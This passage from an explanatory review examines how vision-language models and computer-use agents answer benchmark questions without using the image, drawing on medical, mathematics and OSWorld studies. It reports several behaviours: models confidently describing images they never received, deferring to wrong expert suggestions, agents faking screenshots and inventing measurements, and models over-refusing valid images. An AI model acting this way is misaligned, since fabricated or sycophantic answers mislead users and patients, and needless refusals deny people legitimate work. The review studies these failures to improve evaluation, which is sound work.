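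The models rarely pointed out that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues also wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them without pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence in 57% to 75% of cases.

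### When models decline to answer

Croteau and Heffernan, in *Seeing Is Solving*, found by contrast that models rarely solved mathematics problems without the figure. They gave six models from OpenAI and xAI 376 middle-school problems, three times each, with and without the figure. Without it, the models declined to answer in 95.4% to 98.9% of runs and answered correctly in at most 2.7%.

In one problem, Kiran makes a picture frame by bending wire around an 8-by-10-inch rectangle, and the model must find the frame's perimeter. The figure shows that the wire forms a row of semicircles along each side, so the answer is 62.8 inches. Without the figure, OpenAI's o3 assumed a plain rectangle in one run and answered 36, while xAI's Grok 4 declined to answer and asked for the figure or a description.

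Two differences in method probably explain much of the contrast with *Mirage*. Croteau and Heffernan required every response to state whether the problem was solvable, which reminded the models that they could decline. They also kept only problems whose text left out information needed to solve them, and dropped six after correct answers without the figure prompted a review. In the other benchmarks, the answers to many questions can be guessed from the wording.

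Models that readily decline to answer without an image can also decline when they have it. Grok 4 did so in 31.7% of runs that included the figure. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. After training, models gave answers based on blank or wrong images in 3–18% of cases, down from 45–88%, but they also began refusing some valid images.

### Text that contradicts the image

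*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4V Turbo on 945 picture quizzes from a medical journal, each with five options. The model scored 63% with the picture and text, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the picture alone.

The researchers then took the 348 cases that the model had answered correctly from the picture alone. When they added a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague, its accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. When they added an invented patient history that pointed to another disease, it fell to 6.8%. The 100% baseline slightly exaggerates both drops, because the model sometimes switched between two options between runs and would have missed some of these cases on a second attempt anyway.

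Newer models still have this weakness. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested five models from early 2026 on 100 cases with images and 100 described in text. The models diagnosed 53.5% to 65.0% of the cases correctly, but only 28.5% to 44.0% when the prompt said that a radiologist had made a specific wrong diagnosis.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the image and text cases. A model that defers to a supposed expert may do so whatever form the evidence takes, so the drop in Buckley and colleagues' test could come from deference as well as from a preference for text over images.

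### Swapping the image

Researchers can avoid the problem of deference by keeping the question the same and changing the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's, which sometimes reversed the correct answer and sometimes left it unchanged.

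The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" regardless of the image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether or not the correct answer had changed. Four systems used the image, but they kept 40% to 52% of their originally correct answers when the correct answer was reversed.

Text shortcuts can't explain all of those unchanged answers, because one of the four systems is a simple classifier that receives only the X-ray. It kept about 40% of its correct answers with the replacement X-rays, so it must have misread many of those X-rays. A changed answer is therefore better evidence that a model uses the image than an unchanged answer is that it ignores the image.

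The study also included a language model that never received the X-rays. It scored 55.3%, higher than two of the multimodal models, although always answering "no" would have scored 52.0%.

### Computer tasks without the screen

The review of OSWorld by Epoch AI, mentioned earlier, shows how common this shortcut is in computer tasks. One reviewer examined all 361 tasks, and another checked a sample:

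| Share of tasks | How an agent can do them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| About 15% | Using only a terminal | Install an extension in a code editor |
| A further 30% or so | Replacing much of the clicking with commands and scripts | Fill each blank spreadsheet cell with the value above it |

The grader checks only the final state of the computer, so it accepts either method. Removing an agent's code tools doesn't fully prevent the shortcut, because Epoch AI saw agents without such tools install software for editing spreadsheets with code.

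Later evidence suggests that agents can do more without visual input than Epoch AI estimated. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using only the command line, with no view of the screen, solved most OSWorld tasks. It was about as accurate as an agent that used the same model with vision, and it took half as many steps.

Agents that can use either commands or the screen often use commands. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent for which commands made up 40.7% of actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0. These are shares of actions, so they don't show how many tasks the agent could have done without the screen.

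Claude Fable 5 got one of the highest OSWorld scores using only screenshots, so a high score doesn't depend on solving tasks without the image. But the score alone doesn't show how an agent did the tasks.

### When a shortcut is a flaw

A text shortcut is a flaw in a test meant to measure perception. An agent may fill in a spreadsheet perfectly with a script, but that doesn't show whether it can find the right cell on a screen. Li and colleagues made this objection to existing tests and built WeaveBench from tasks that are supposed to need both the screen and the command line.

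The same script may be the best solution if the test is meant to measure whether the work gets done, since the user wanted the cells filled and probably doesn't care how. Epoch AI considers terminal tasks appropriate in a broad test of computer use, but warns that a higher score may reflect better use of the terminal rather than of the graphical interface.

The medical studies divide in a similar way. Buckley and colleagues point out that doctors also use written information when they interpret images. Asadi and colleagues argue that a model should ask for a missing image instead of answering. These positions are compatible because a patient's history, unlike exam writers' habits, is real evidence about an X-ray.

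A shortcut can be judged by whether it would work outside the benchmark. A command that installs an extension also works on a user's computer. In one part of Lotfinia and colleagues' test, every X-ray shows the finding named in the question, so always answering "yes" scores 100%. In a hospital, the same strategy would diagnose patients with conditions they don't have.

Some shortcuts are flaws under either aim. WeaveBench's grader checks the record of each run for faked screenshots and invented measurements, and gives no credit to runs that contain them. GPT-5.5 passed 53.5% of the tasks when the grader checked only the results, but 33.3% when it also checked how the agent produced them.

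### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to run the same questions without the images and report both scores. This no-image baseline can miss shortcuts when a model declines to answer. The wording of the prompt also affects the score. GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it.

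Testing models without the image can also make questions look solvable from text when they aren't. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers tried to remove questions that models could solve from text. On 303 of its 1,500 questions (20.2%), the models were just as accurate without the image. But all three got 164 of those questions wrong both with and without the image, and only 26 right both times. When the researchers randomly reassigned the no-image results to different questions, the scores still matched on 17.0% of questions, so most of the original matches could be coincidence.

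Another problem with removing every question that a model can answer without the image is that some correct answers are lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues removed any question that at least one of three models got right without the image, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. This filter must have removed many questions that had no shortcut, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of questions.

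The filtering also kept questions that tend to mislead the models. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions with the images, which is worse than guessing, so the score can't be a fair measure of its vision. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are suitable only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

Human checks work better for this purpose because a person can judge whether the text contains enough information to determine the answer, though the judgement isn't always clear-cut. In Croteau and Heffernan's study, two raters judged whether the figure was necessary in a sample of 153 problems and agreed on 88.2% of them.

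People also overlook statistical patterns that are visible only across many questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On questions it hadn't seen, it beat the leading multimodal models and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. This shows that the questions contain patterns a model can exploit, but it doesn't show that models without this training exploit them.

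Giving a model an image that contradicts its other information tests more directly whether the image affects the answer. To test an agent, researchers could redraw the March bar in the sales chart at 390 instead of 470 and leave the file name and the rest of the page unchanged. An agent that enters 390 has almost certainly used the chart. One that enters 470 probably took the number from somewhere else, and one that enters 420 may have looked at the chart and misread it.
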